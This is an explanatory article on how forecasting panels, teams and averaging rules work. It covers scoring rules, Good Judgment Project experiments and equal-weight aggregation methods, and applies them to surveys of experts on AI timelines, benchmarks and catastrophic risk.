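# Team structure and the combining of judgments in forecasting AI capabilities and risks

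## What is a group forecast, and how is its accuracy measured?

A group forecast is a single probability, or a probability distribution over dates or quantities, that represents the judgment of several people. Meteorologists, intelligence analysts and economists have long pooled their estimates, and psychologists and statisticians have studied which ways of pooling work. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on group judgment because no accepted theory predicts what AI systems will be able to do in five years or how much harm they will cause. Research organizations therefore question panels of people and publish a median or an average. How much to trust that number depends on who sat on the panel, whether they talked to one another, how an analyst combined their answers, and whether anyone can eventually check the result.

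### Three kinds of question about AI

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has surveyed AI specialists, proven forecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked much sooner than others.

Some forecasting questions concern near-term benchmarks and milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* summarizes a survey from April and May 2026 in which panelists estimated the longest software task that an AI model would manage by the end of the year. The survey used a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. It gives the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year,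 and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Questions like this one resolve within months, and anyone can then score every answer.

Timeline questions ask when something will happen, so the answer is a probability distribution over years. The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FRI defined as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labor. Because no instrument can detect AGI, FRI counts it as existing once more than half of the panelists agree that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming that it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

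Such a forecast can be fully scored only when the vote goes through or the century ends. Someone who expects AGI soon can be proved right in 2030, while someone who expects it never to arrive has to wait until 2100. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, illustrates the same problem with the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline. A forecaster could exploit this by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over the question's whole planned life and entering zeros for the days after an early resolution.

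Questions about catastrophic or existential risk are the hardest to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, that will barely show whether the optimists or the pessimists were more accurate, and if one does happen, few people would care about forecasting accuracy. The survey also asked about a much smaller event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought it 62% likely by 2050, and gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. That question may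 be resolved within a few years, but a forecaster who judges industrial accidents and cyberattacks well may still misjudge an event that kills 800 million people.

### Who forecasts, and in what arrangement

Panels on AI usually include two kinds of forecaster. A domain expert is someone the organizers chose for their knowledge of AI or its risks. LEAP's experts include computer scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. A superforecaster is a generalist with a top accuracy record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year.

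The superforecasters came out of a contest to forecast world events that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011. Five university groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project won. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes its methods. The questions were specific, for instance whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012, and stayed open for 102 days on average. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the project began with 2,246 participants, randomly assigned them to twelve experimental conditions, and after a year took the five most accurate people from each. These 60 people, roughly the top 2%, then worked in five teams of twelve.

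In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AI researchers know the field but are not trained forecasters, while superforecasters are trained in forecasting but do not know the field. They add that no data show how much weight to give each group's forecasts of AGI.

The same people can also work under different arrangements. In an independent poll, each person answers alone and an analyst combines the answers afterward. Members have little chance to pick up one another's errors, but they don't learn useful facts from one another either. In a team that confers, members share news, criticize one another's reasons, and either agree on a number or submit separate ones. Mellers and colleagues list the known hazards of conferring: some members make little effort, some copy whoever spoke early, and groups tend to discuss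 what everyone already knows and miss facts that only one person knows.

A Delphi panel is meant to let members exchange reasons without social pressure. Members answer anonymously, a moderator shares the spread of answers and the arguments for them, and members revise over one or more further rounds. The Good Judgment Project tried a more limited version, in which "crowd-belief" forecasters worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts. Forecasters who see this information may copy it. Metaculus hides its running median, the Community Prediction, during the early part of many tournament questions because forecasters could otherwise earn decent scores by repeating it.

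In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. A price of 70 cents serves as a group probability of 70%. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than 70% has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, so traders who stake more money have more influence on the forecast.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The rule began in the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950) applied it to rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier added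 the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. The IARPA tournament kept that version, so halving its published scores for yes-or-no questions puts them on the 0-to-1 scale.

Brier wanted a score that no forecaster could improve by stating something other than an honest opinion. Statisticians call such a rule proper. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by issuing the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the score is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² otherwise, which averages out to

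p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the randomness of the event itself, which nobody can reduce. The second is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Some scoring rules that look sensible reward exaggeration instead. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability placed on whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average under that rule, while an exaggerated 5% earns 0.80.

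The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score below 0. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. Metaculus builds its scores on this rule, while Good Judgment Open uses Brier's, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). For timelines, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the probability density at the date the event occurs. LEAP's median expert, assuming AGI arrives, spread 25% over the eleven years from 2039 to 2050, or about 2.3% a year. If the vote went through in 2045, that forecast would score about −3.8, and one that put 5% on that year would score −3.0.

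The two rules treat small probabilities differently, and so do percentage points and log odds, two ways of measuring the distance between forecasts. Log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. The step from 0.1% to 1% is as large as the step from 50% to 50.9% in percentage points, but more than sixty times as large in log odds.

| Forecast | Log odds | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
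|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.3 | −0.11 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.980 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | −0.01 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.9 | −0.001 |

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% and another puts it at 1%, the median expert's figures for slow and rapid progress respectively. Their odds differ about twelvefold, which could matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. But if no catastrophe happens by 2030, their Brier scores will differ by only 0.0001 and their log scores by 0.009. Metaculus would not accept the 0.08% forecast, because its minimum is 0.1%.

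An average score over many questions reflects both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. Brier examined 85 rain forecasts in this way and found that rain followed only about half of those at 80% or higher. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reproduces a prompt that describes it as giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that do not.

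A forecaster can be well calibrated but have poor resolution. If it rains on three of ten days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster who says 60% on five of the days, including all three wet ones, and 0% on the other five is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.12. The difference of 0.09 is entirely due to resolution. Similarly, a panel that gave every proposed AI milestone the historical success rate of such milestones could be perfectly calibrated but of little help to anyone choosing between them.

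### Why an average beats its typical member

Mellers and colleagues cite numerous studies in which pooled judgments were generally more accurate than one person's. Part of that result is pure algebra. Write each member's error as the member's distance from the group mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome. Square the sum and average over the members. The cross term drops out, because distances from a mean add up to zero, and what remains is

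squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − spread of the forecasts,

where the spread is the average squared distance from the mean, or variance.

Suppose three people give probabilities of 40%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.153. The mean forecast is 66.7% and scores 0.111, which is better by 0.042, the variance of the three forecasts. Had the event not happened, the members would have averaged 0.487 and the mean forecast would have scored 0.444, again 0.042 better. The gain from averaging is the same whether or not the event happens, and it is zero only if everyone gives the same number.

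The identity means only that the average forecast always beats the score a person could expect from picking one member at random. On this question, the members at 70% and 90% both beat the average. More disagreement also does not necessarily improve the group's score. Adding a fourth member who says 5% raises the spread from 0.042 to 0.103, but it raises the members' average error by more, so the group's score worsens from 0.111 to 0.238.

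Averaging also fails to remove error that the members share. If a flawed benchmark leads every member to a forecast 20 points too high, their mean will be 20 points too high, however many members there are. Shared error may be large on AI questions, where members read the same papers and watch the same product launches.

### Telling skill from luck

A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of their skill. When events have a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who always says 90% will outscore one who correctly says 70% on about seven questions out of ten. The overconfident forecaster's average score is worse only because they lose by much more on the other three.

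Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated how reliably tournament scores identify the better forecaster. Over 100 questions, a forecaster whose typical error was 5 percentage points smaller than a rival's got the better score about 75% of the time, and one with a 10-point advantage did so about 90% of the time. Scores were less reliable at identifying the best forecaster in a large field. With 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 points, the winner tended to be around the hundredth most accurate. The most accurate contestants gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many slightly less accurate ones scored higher because their errors happened to be lucky. The effect weakened when Aldous made the whole field less accurate, and the model assumes that contestants err independently, which real ones do not.

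Repeated success on new questions is better evidence of skill than a single win. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters maintained their accuracy for two years running, over hundreds of questions. If their earlier success had been only luck, their scores would have fallen back toward the average. However, they were by then working in elite teams, so their later scores reflect both their own skill and the benefit of working with other strong forecasters.

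Small gaps in accuracy take even more questions to detect. In a Metaculus contest in the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculated that two equally good sides would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

Near-term AI questions can give forecasters a long track record, but it contains less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests. A single burst of progress raises scores on many benchmarks at once, so fifty questions about benchmarks may amount to far fewer separate tests. Metaculus gives strongly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments for this reason. AGI and global catastrophe each provide only one outcome to score, and neither question has resolved. Anyone judging forecasters on those subjects has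 to use their record on other questions, and Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant, vaguely defined ones.

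## Do people forecast better in teams than alone?

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some volunteers to forecast alone and others to forecast in teams, and the people in teams were clearly more accurate. But an organizer can also average the forecasts of people working alone, so a team is only worth setting up if it beats that average. The evidence suggests that teams do beat it, but by less than they beat individual forecasters.

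### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

In the first season, from September 2011 to April 2012, Mellers and colleagues randomly divided 1,593 forecasters among nine conditions, combining three levels of contact with three training options. Some people worked alone, some were crowd-belief forecasters, who also saw other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. In each group, about a third took a 45-minute module on probabilistic reasoning, a third took one on building scenarios, and a third had no training. The probability module taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for overconfidence.

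Team members exchanged news articles and criticized one another's reasoning on a website, but each person entered a separate forecast and nobody had to agree. The organizers also taught the teams how to criticize constructively and insist on good evidence. The results therefore apply to trained teams, and teams without this training may do worse.

For the second season, the researchers kept the teams and the probability module, which had worked best, and capped teams at 15 people. Each of the four combinations of training and teamwork had slightly more than 200 people, and the 60 superforecasters worked in their own elite teams. The table gives that season's average Brier scores, on the tournament's 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

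| Second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, trained people in teams scored 22% better than trained people working alone, and superforecasters scored another 32% better than the trained teams. Teams also did best in the first season, when people who could see others' forecasts but not discuss them scored between the teams and the people who couldn't see others' forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that teams had an advantage in all four years of the tournament.

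Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, measured these effects among 743 people who forecast in both seasons. Working in a team had a correlation of −0.30 with a person's Brier score, and probability training had one of −0.17 (lower scores are better). Team membership was more strongly correlated with accuracy than any personal trait they tested, including abstract reasoning (−0.23) and political knowledge (about −0.2), but it accounted for only about 9% of the variation in forecasters' scores.

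These volunteers were not typical of the public. All had a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and on average they scored as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. They chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each forecast with others on the same question to keep anyone from gaining by picking easy ones.

### Separating teamwork from talent

The superforecasters' lead could come from their own skill or from having strong teammates. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) separated the two with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. Forecasters who barely qualified for an elite team had almost the same first-year records as those who barely missed, so any gap between the two groups in the second year probably came from the invitation to join.

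The invited forecasters did better by 0.265 standard deviations of the scores on a typical question, with a standard error of 0.035. The researchers counted everyone invited, including those who declined. This kept the more motivated people who accepted from inflating the result, but probably makes the estimate too low.

The gap shows that elite teams improved people who were already very good. It doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because the people invited also got a flattering title and strong colleagues, and they seem to have put in more effort. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, according to Mellers and colleagues. The random assignment of ordinary volunteers is better evidence on whether an organizer should put a given set of people into teams. In that experiment, the benefit of teamwork persisted after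 the researchers adjusted for how early people forecast and how often they updated.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model to find out why teams and training help. The model divides a forecaster's error into three parts, which the paper illustrates with a coin game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%.

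Suppose that forecasters are estimating the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. One forecaster sees the first toss and should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary with the outcome because they reflect information. Another forecaster is biased, wrongly believing that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and says 36%, which is too high on average. A third sees the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. This person's forecasts also swing between 0% and 50%, but the swings are noise because they are unrelated to the outcome.

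The full model represents everything that bears on an event as a hidden quantity Z*, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster perceives an imperfect version of it, Z, and the three parts are

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect foresight. Forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, so they report the probability that would be right if both were zero. That probability is Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

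Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to yes-or-no questions from the tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They calculated how much of each improvement in the Brier score came from changes in bias, information and noise. Because the effect of reducing noise depends on how much bias and information a person has, they changed the three in all six orders and averaged the results. The scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale, and the percentages are reductions in the first group's Brier score.

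| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained: alone, then in teams | 0.22, 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained: alone, then in teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams, then superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction accounts for 59% of the modeled gain from teamwork among untrained people and 45% among trained people. Bias reduction accounts for 26% and 34%, and information contributes least. Teamwork improved the raw scores of trained people by about a quarter, but the three parts add up to an improvement of only 18%, so the model does not capture some of the benefit.

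The bias was toward expecting too much change. The status quo changed on only about 19% of the questions, and most groups put the chance higher than that. Teams reduced this bias. The training module was also designed to reduce bias, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suggest that teams reduced bias because the organizers had warned them about groupthink and told them to engage with arguments they disliked.

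### How much a team adds to an average

All these scores measure individuals, and individual scores can improve without the group's forecast improving. Take the three forecasters from the earlier example, who said 40%, 70% and 90% before an event that then happened. If they compare numbers and all move to their mean of 66.7%, their average Brier score improves from 0.153 to 0.111. But the group's forecast was already 66.7%, so its score stays at 0.111.

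Averaging many people's forecasts removes noise without any discussion, because random mistakes tend to cancel. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Bias remains after averaging because members share it, and averaging also makes poor use of facts that only a few members know. This suggests that a large team improves on a large independent poll mainly by reducing bias and spreading information. In the model, those two effects amounted to about 10% of the Brier score for trained forecasters and 6% for untrained ones.

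*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) collects figures from the project's own publications that fit this estimate. People in teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone, but ordinary teams beat "the wisdom of the crowd" by only about 10%. The two comparisons may not cover the same people and questions. Still, both approaches imply that the advantage of teams over a well-averaged poll is roughly half their advantage over people working alone.

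### What the most accurate teams did

Horowitz and colleagues also studied the comments that forecasters wrote during the second and third years to explain their forecasts. Members of elite teams commented more often on each question, wrote longer first comments and continued the discussion afterward. They also shared the commenting more evenly. The most talkative member of an elite team typically wrote about four times as many comments as the average member. In ordinary teams, one person wrote at least eight times as many as the average member on about half of the questions.

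Horowitz and colleagues found that teams were more accurate when more of their members commented on a typical question, even after adjusting for training and elite status. The benefit leveled off once about 40% of members took part. The researchers also used software to sort comments into topics based on which words tend to occur together. In elite teams, forecasts were more accurate when a comment both referred to teammates' work and added new information or probabilistic reasoning. The evidence for the combination with probabilistic reasoning was weaker, and neither pattern appeared in ordinary teams.

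Good forecasters may enjoy writing long comments, so the link between comments and accuracy doesn't prove that commenting more would make a team more accurate. The design of the teams may matter as much as the comments. The teams had no appointed leader, and most members used pseudonyms, so rank and reputation outside the tournament had little influence. Members could also see one another's accuracy scores, so they had good reason to listen to whoever had been right most often.

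### Teams against prediction markets

Prediction markets are another way to pool knowledge without a meeting. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to submit probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the submitted probabilities.

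The ranking reversed once the researchers combined the team forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and adjusted the result for overcaution. Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* describes these polls of teams of up to 15 people as the most accurate method in the study. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the comparison left out the superforecasters.

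The market beats a simple mean partly because it gives more weight to confident traders, who stake more, and less to those who keep losing, who run out of money. The algorithm gives polls a similar advantage, but it needs a record of who has been right. That may explain why Kokotajlo quotes an apparently opposite result, in which markets beat ordinary teams by about 20% and elite teams beat markets by 15% to 30%.

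Markets and polls also reflect partly different knowledge. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining traders' stated probabilities with market prices gave better forecasts than the prices alone. *Crowd Prediction Systems* tested both methods with elite and ordinary forecasters and found that the choice of people mattered more than the choice of method. Small elite crowds were more accurate than larger ordinary ones, while markets and team polls were about equally accurate.

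### When seeing other people's answers hurts

A 2011 laboratory experiment gives the strongest reason to keep forecasters apart. In it, 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their estimates over five rounds. Some saw the average of the other participants' answers, some saw every answer, and a control group saw no one else's. The estimates of those who saw others' answers, or their average, moved closer together, but their collective error did not shrink.

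The narrower range of answers often left the truth near its edge or outside it, so the range would have misled a decision-maker about how uncertain the group should be. The participants also grew more confident as they converged, although they had not become more accurate.

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* tested social influence much more widely, with over 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. In some cases, seeing others' answers led people to herd and made the crowd's answer worse.

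Other experiments have found conditions in which influence helps. In a 2017 study by Joshua Becker and two colleagues, the group's average became more accurate as people revised their answers, provided everyone had similar influence, because those furthest from the truth tended to change their answers most. But when everyone could see one central person's answer, the group drifted toward it, whether it was good or bad.

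Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of more than 5,000 people general-knowledge questions, then had groups of five discuss them and agree on answers. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

These results can be reconciled with the Good Judgment Project's because participants shared different kinds of information. Those in the 2011 experiment saw one another's numbers without reasons, so they could copy one another but could not learn anything new about the question. Tournament teams shared articles and arguments over several months. The practical problem for a panel's organizer is to let people exchange reasons without letting an early or prominent number pull everyone toward it.

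### Estimating before and after discussion

Some protocols address that problem by asking for private estimates twice. Each person first researches the question and writes down a forecast without seeing anyone else's. The group then sees all the forecasts and discusses why they differ. Finally, everyone gives a second private forecast, and an analyst combines these without requiring agreement. Because the independent forecasts are on record, the organizer can later check whether the discussion added information or merely produced agreement.

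Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental evidence on Delphi panels in 1999. In twelve studies, the panels were more accurate than the averaged judgments of people who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two studies and about equal in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of the studies used students and simple tasks, so the results are better evidence that the method works in general than that it works for specialists forecasting their own field.

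The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) allows more open discussion. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* describes how University of Melbourne researchers used it in the IARPA tournament, first by email and then on an online platform. Participants shared sources, justified their estimates, and rated the quality of the information others supplied.

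The Melbourne researchers belonged to one of the university teams that the Good Judgment Project beat. Their loss is weak evidence against IDEA, because the competitors differed in their volunteers, training and algorithms as well as in how their members discussed questions. A fair test would randomly assign similar people to the two protocols. Good Judgment teams could discuss a question before anyone recorded a forecast, so the project's results cannot show how much a private first round would have helped.

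### How far the findings carry over to AI

The advantage of teams should carry over to near-term questions about AI benchmarks, because these resemble the tournament's questions. Both kinds resolve within months and give members regular scores, and people who follow the news closely do better on both. Teams could be especially useful when specialists know how a benchmark works and generalists know how often similar forecasts have come true, since discussion lets each group use the other's knowledge.

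Teams forecasting AGI lack several of the conditions that helped the tournament teams. In the tournament, the organizers updated everyone's scores whenever a question closed, so team members could soon see whose judgment to trust. A team discussing whether AGI will arrive by 2040 gets no such feedback for years, so its members may defer to whoever is most senior or confident. Kokotajlo, writing for an organization that studies AI timelines, notes that geopolitical events become much harder to predict beyond about two years, and that the tournament offers no direct evidence on how predictable advanced AI is. Kokotajlo still expects the good habits to transfer, because people who forecast one kind of geopolitical question well tended to forecast other kinds well too.

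The bias, information and noise results suggest that teams forecasting AI would probably find it easier to reduce noise than bias. Discussion should reduce noise because forecasters still have to turn vague impressions into numbers, but a large independent poll already removes much of it. Tournament teams could correct their tendency to expect change by looking up how often similar changes had happened. Nobody has a comparable record for AGI, so a team cannot easily tell whether its members are too excited about AI or too skeptical. A team drawn from a single laboratory or school of thought might only strengthen its members' shared error.

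Catastrophic risks are even less like the questions the tournament tested. Kokotajlo reports that its organizers chose questions with reasonable answers between about 10% and 90%, whereas many forecasts of AI catastrophe are around 1% or lower. Skilled groups did badly on one question with an unlikely outcome, which asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The tournament had so few such events that it can't show whether teams handle them well or badly.

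Rankings can also distort small probabilities. Satopää and colleagues noticed that superforecasters' estimates fell too low about ten days before questions resolved, and suspect competition was the cause. Someone who believes an event is 5% likely but reports 0.5% gets a slightly better score if the event doesn't happen, and a few of those gains may be enough to win. A panel forecasting AI risks would create the same temptation if it ranked its members, since they would be penalized for underestimating the chance of a catastrophe only if it happened.

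Discussing AI risk may also change fewer minds than discussing elections and treaties. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), AI experts and superforecasters debated the risk for months, but their views barely converged.

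## How should separate forecasts be averaged?

Whether people forecast alone or in teams, an analyst has to combine their probabilities into a single number. The simplest rules give everyone equal weight, although an analyst who has the forecasters' track records can give more weight to those with the best records. When every forecast lies between 10% and 90%, the equal-weight rules usually give similar answers. Forecasts about AI often span a wider range, and the choice of rule can then double or halve the published number.

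### Four equal-weight rules

If five people put the chance of an event at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, the arithmetic mean is 11.6%. The 40% forecast contributes 8 of those 11.6 points, and the other four forecasts are all below the mean.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 2%, 5% and 10%, which average 5.7%.

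The geometric mean of odds averages the forecasts as log odds. The five forecasts have log odds of −4.60, −3.89, −2.94, −2.20 and −0.41, which average −2.81. Converting back gives odds of e^−2.81, or 0.060, and a probability of 0.060/1.060 = 5.7%. The match with the trimmed mean is a coincidence and disappears if an extreme answer changes.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Geometric mean of odds |
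|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 11.6% | 5% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Lowest falls to 0.01% | 11.4% | 5% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Highest rises to 80% | 19.6% | 5% | 5.7% | 8.0% |

The best rule depends on whether the extreme answers contain information. If the person at 0.01% knows of an obstacle that the others have missed, the mean makes little use of that knowledge, because one low answer barely moves it. If that person is just overconfident, the geometric mean of odds lets one bad answer cut the group's estimate by more than half. A single answer of 0% would make the estimate zero. The median and the trimmed mean limit the influence of careless outliers, but also that of well-informed ones.

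The mean of the probabilities is exactly right when one forecaster has the correct view and nobody knows which one. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on an online forum, discusses someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and cannot tell whom to trust. The post recommends the mean, 5.5%, and calls the geometric mean of odds, 3.2%, a bad answer.

The mean also keeps related forecasts consistent. Suppose one person gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving before 2030, a 9% chance in the 2030s and a 90% chance of arriving later or never, while another gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The means are 20.5%, 24.5% and 55%, which add up to 100%. The geometric means of odds give 7.6%, 20.4% and 60%, which add up to only 88%. Rescaling them to 100% puts the chance of AGI before 2040 at 32%, but directly combining the two people's chances of AGI before 2040, 10% and 80%, gives 40%.

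The geometric mean of odds is consistent in a different way. If a new result leads the experts at 1% and 10% to multiply their odds by five, their forecasts become 4.8% and 35.7%, and the geometric mean of odds becomes 14.3%. Multiplying the old aggregate's odds by five also gives 14.3%, so it makes no difference whether the experts update before or after the analyst combines their forecasts. The order does matter for the mean, which is 20.3% if the experts update first and 22.5% if the analyst averages first.

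A supporter of the mean can reply that the new result is also evidence about the experts. The expert at 10% had thought the result more likely, and so deserves more weight afterward. Weighting the two experts by the probability each had given the result raises the mean of their updated forecasts to 22.5%, which removes the inconsistency. The argument from updating therefore favors the geometric mean of odds only if the analyst keeps the weights equal throughout.

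Each of these two averaging methods also matches a common scoring rule. The mean beats the members' average Brier score by the same amount whether or not the event happens, and the geometric mean of odds does the same on the logarithmic score. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the geometric mean of odds is 25%, which beats the members' average log score by 0.11 either way. Someone who cares about the difference between 0.1% and 1% has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score and, for the same reason, the geometric mean of odds.

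### Tests on resolved questions

In 1978 David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the mean probability and the geometric mean of odds did about equally well. The individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules seldom differ much. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues found that the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the mean or median probability on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 people had forecast.

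The largest comparison came from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who study AI risk publish. In 2021, Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds there as the default rule. A commenter, Simon M, tested this on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and the data supported Sevilla. The two agreed on averaging odds rather than probabilities but disagreed about extremizing, which means pushing the average away from 50%.

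In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla then reused Simon M's code on 899 questions. The table gives the results for the simple rules, with and without extra weight for recent forecasts. Lower Brier scores and log scores closer to zero are better.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts favored | Log score, equal weights | Log score, recent forecasts favored |
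|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | −0.410 | −0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | −0.418 | −0.381 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | −0.439 | −0.392 |

All of these rules do far better than answering 36%, the share of questions that resolved Yes, every time. That constant forecast gets a Brier score of 0.230 and a log score of −0.652. The choice among the rules changes the Brier score by at most 0.008. Favoring recent forecasts improves it by 0.013 to 0.016, about twice as much, because older forecasts miss the latest news. A survey on AI that mixes answers from before and after a major model release could therefore lose more accuracy by including outdated answers than by using the wrong kind of average.

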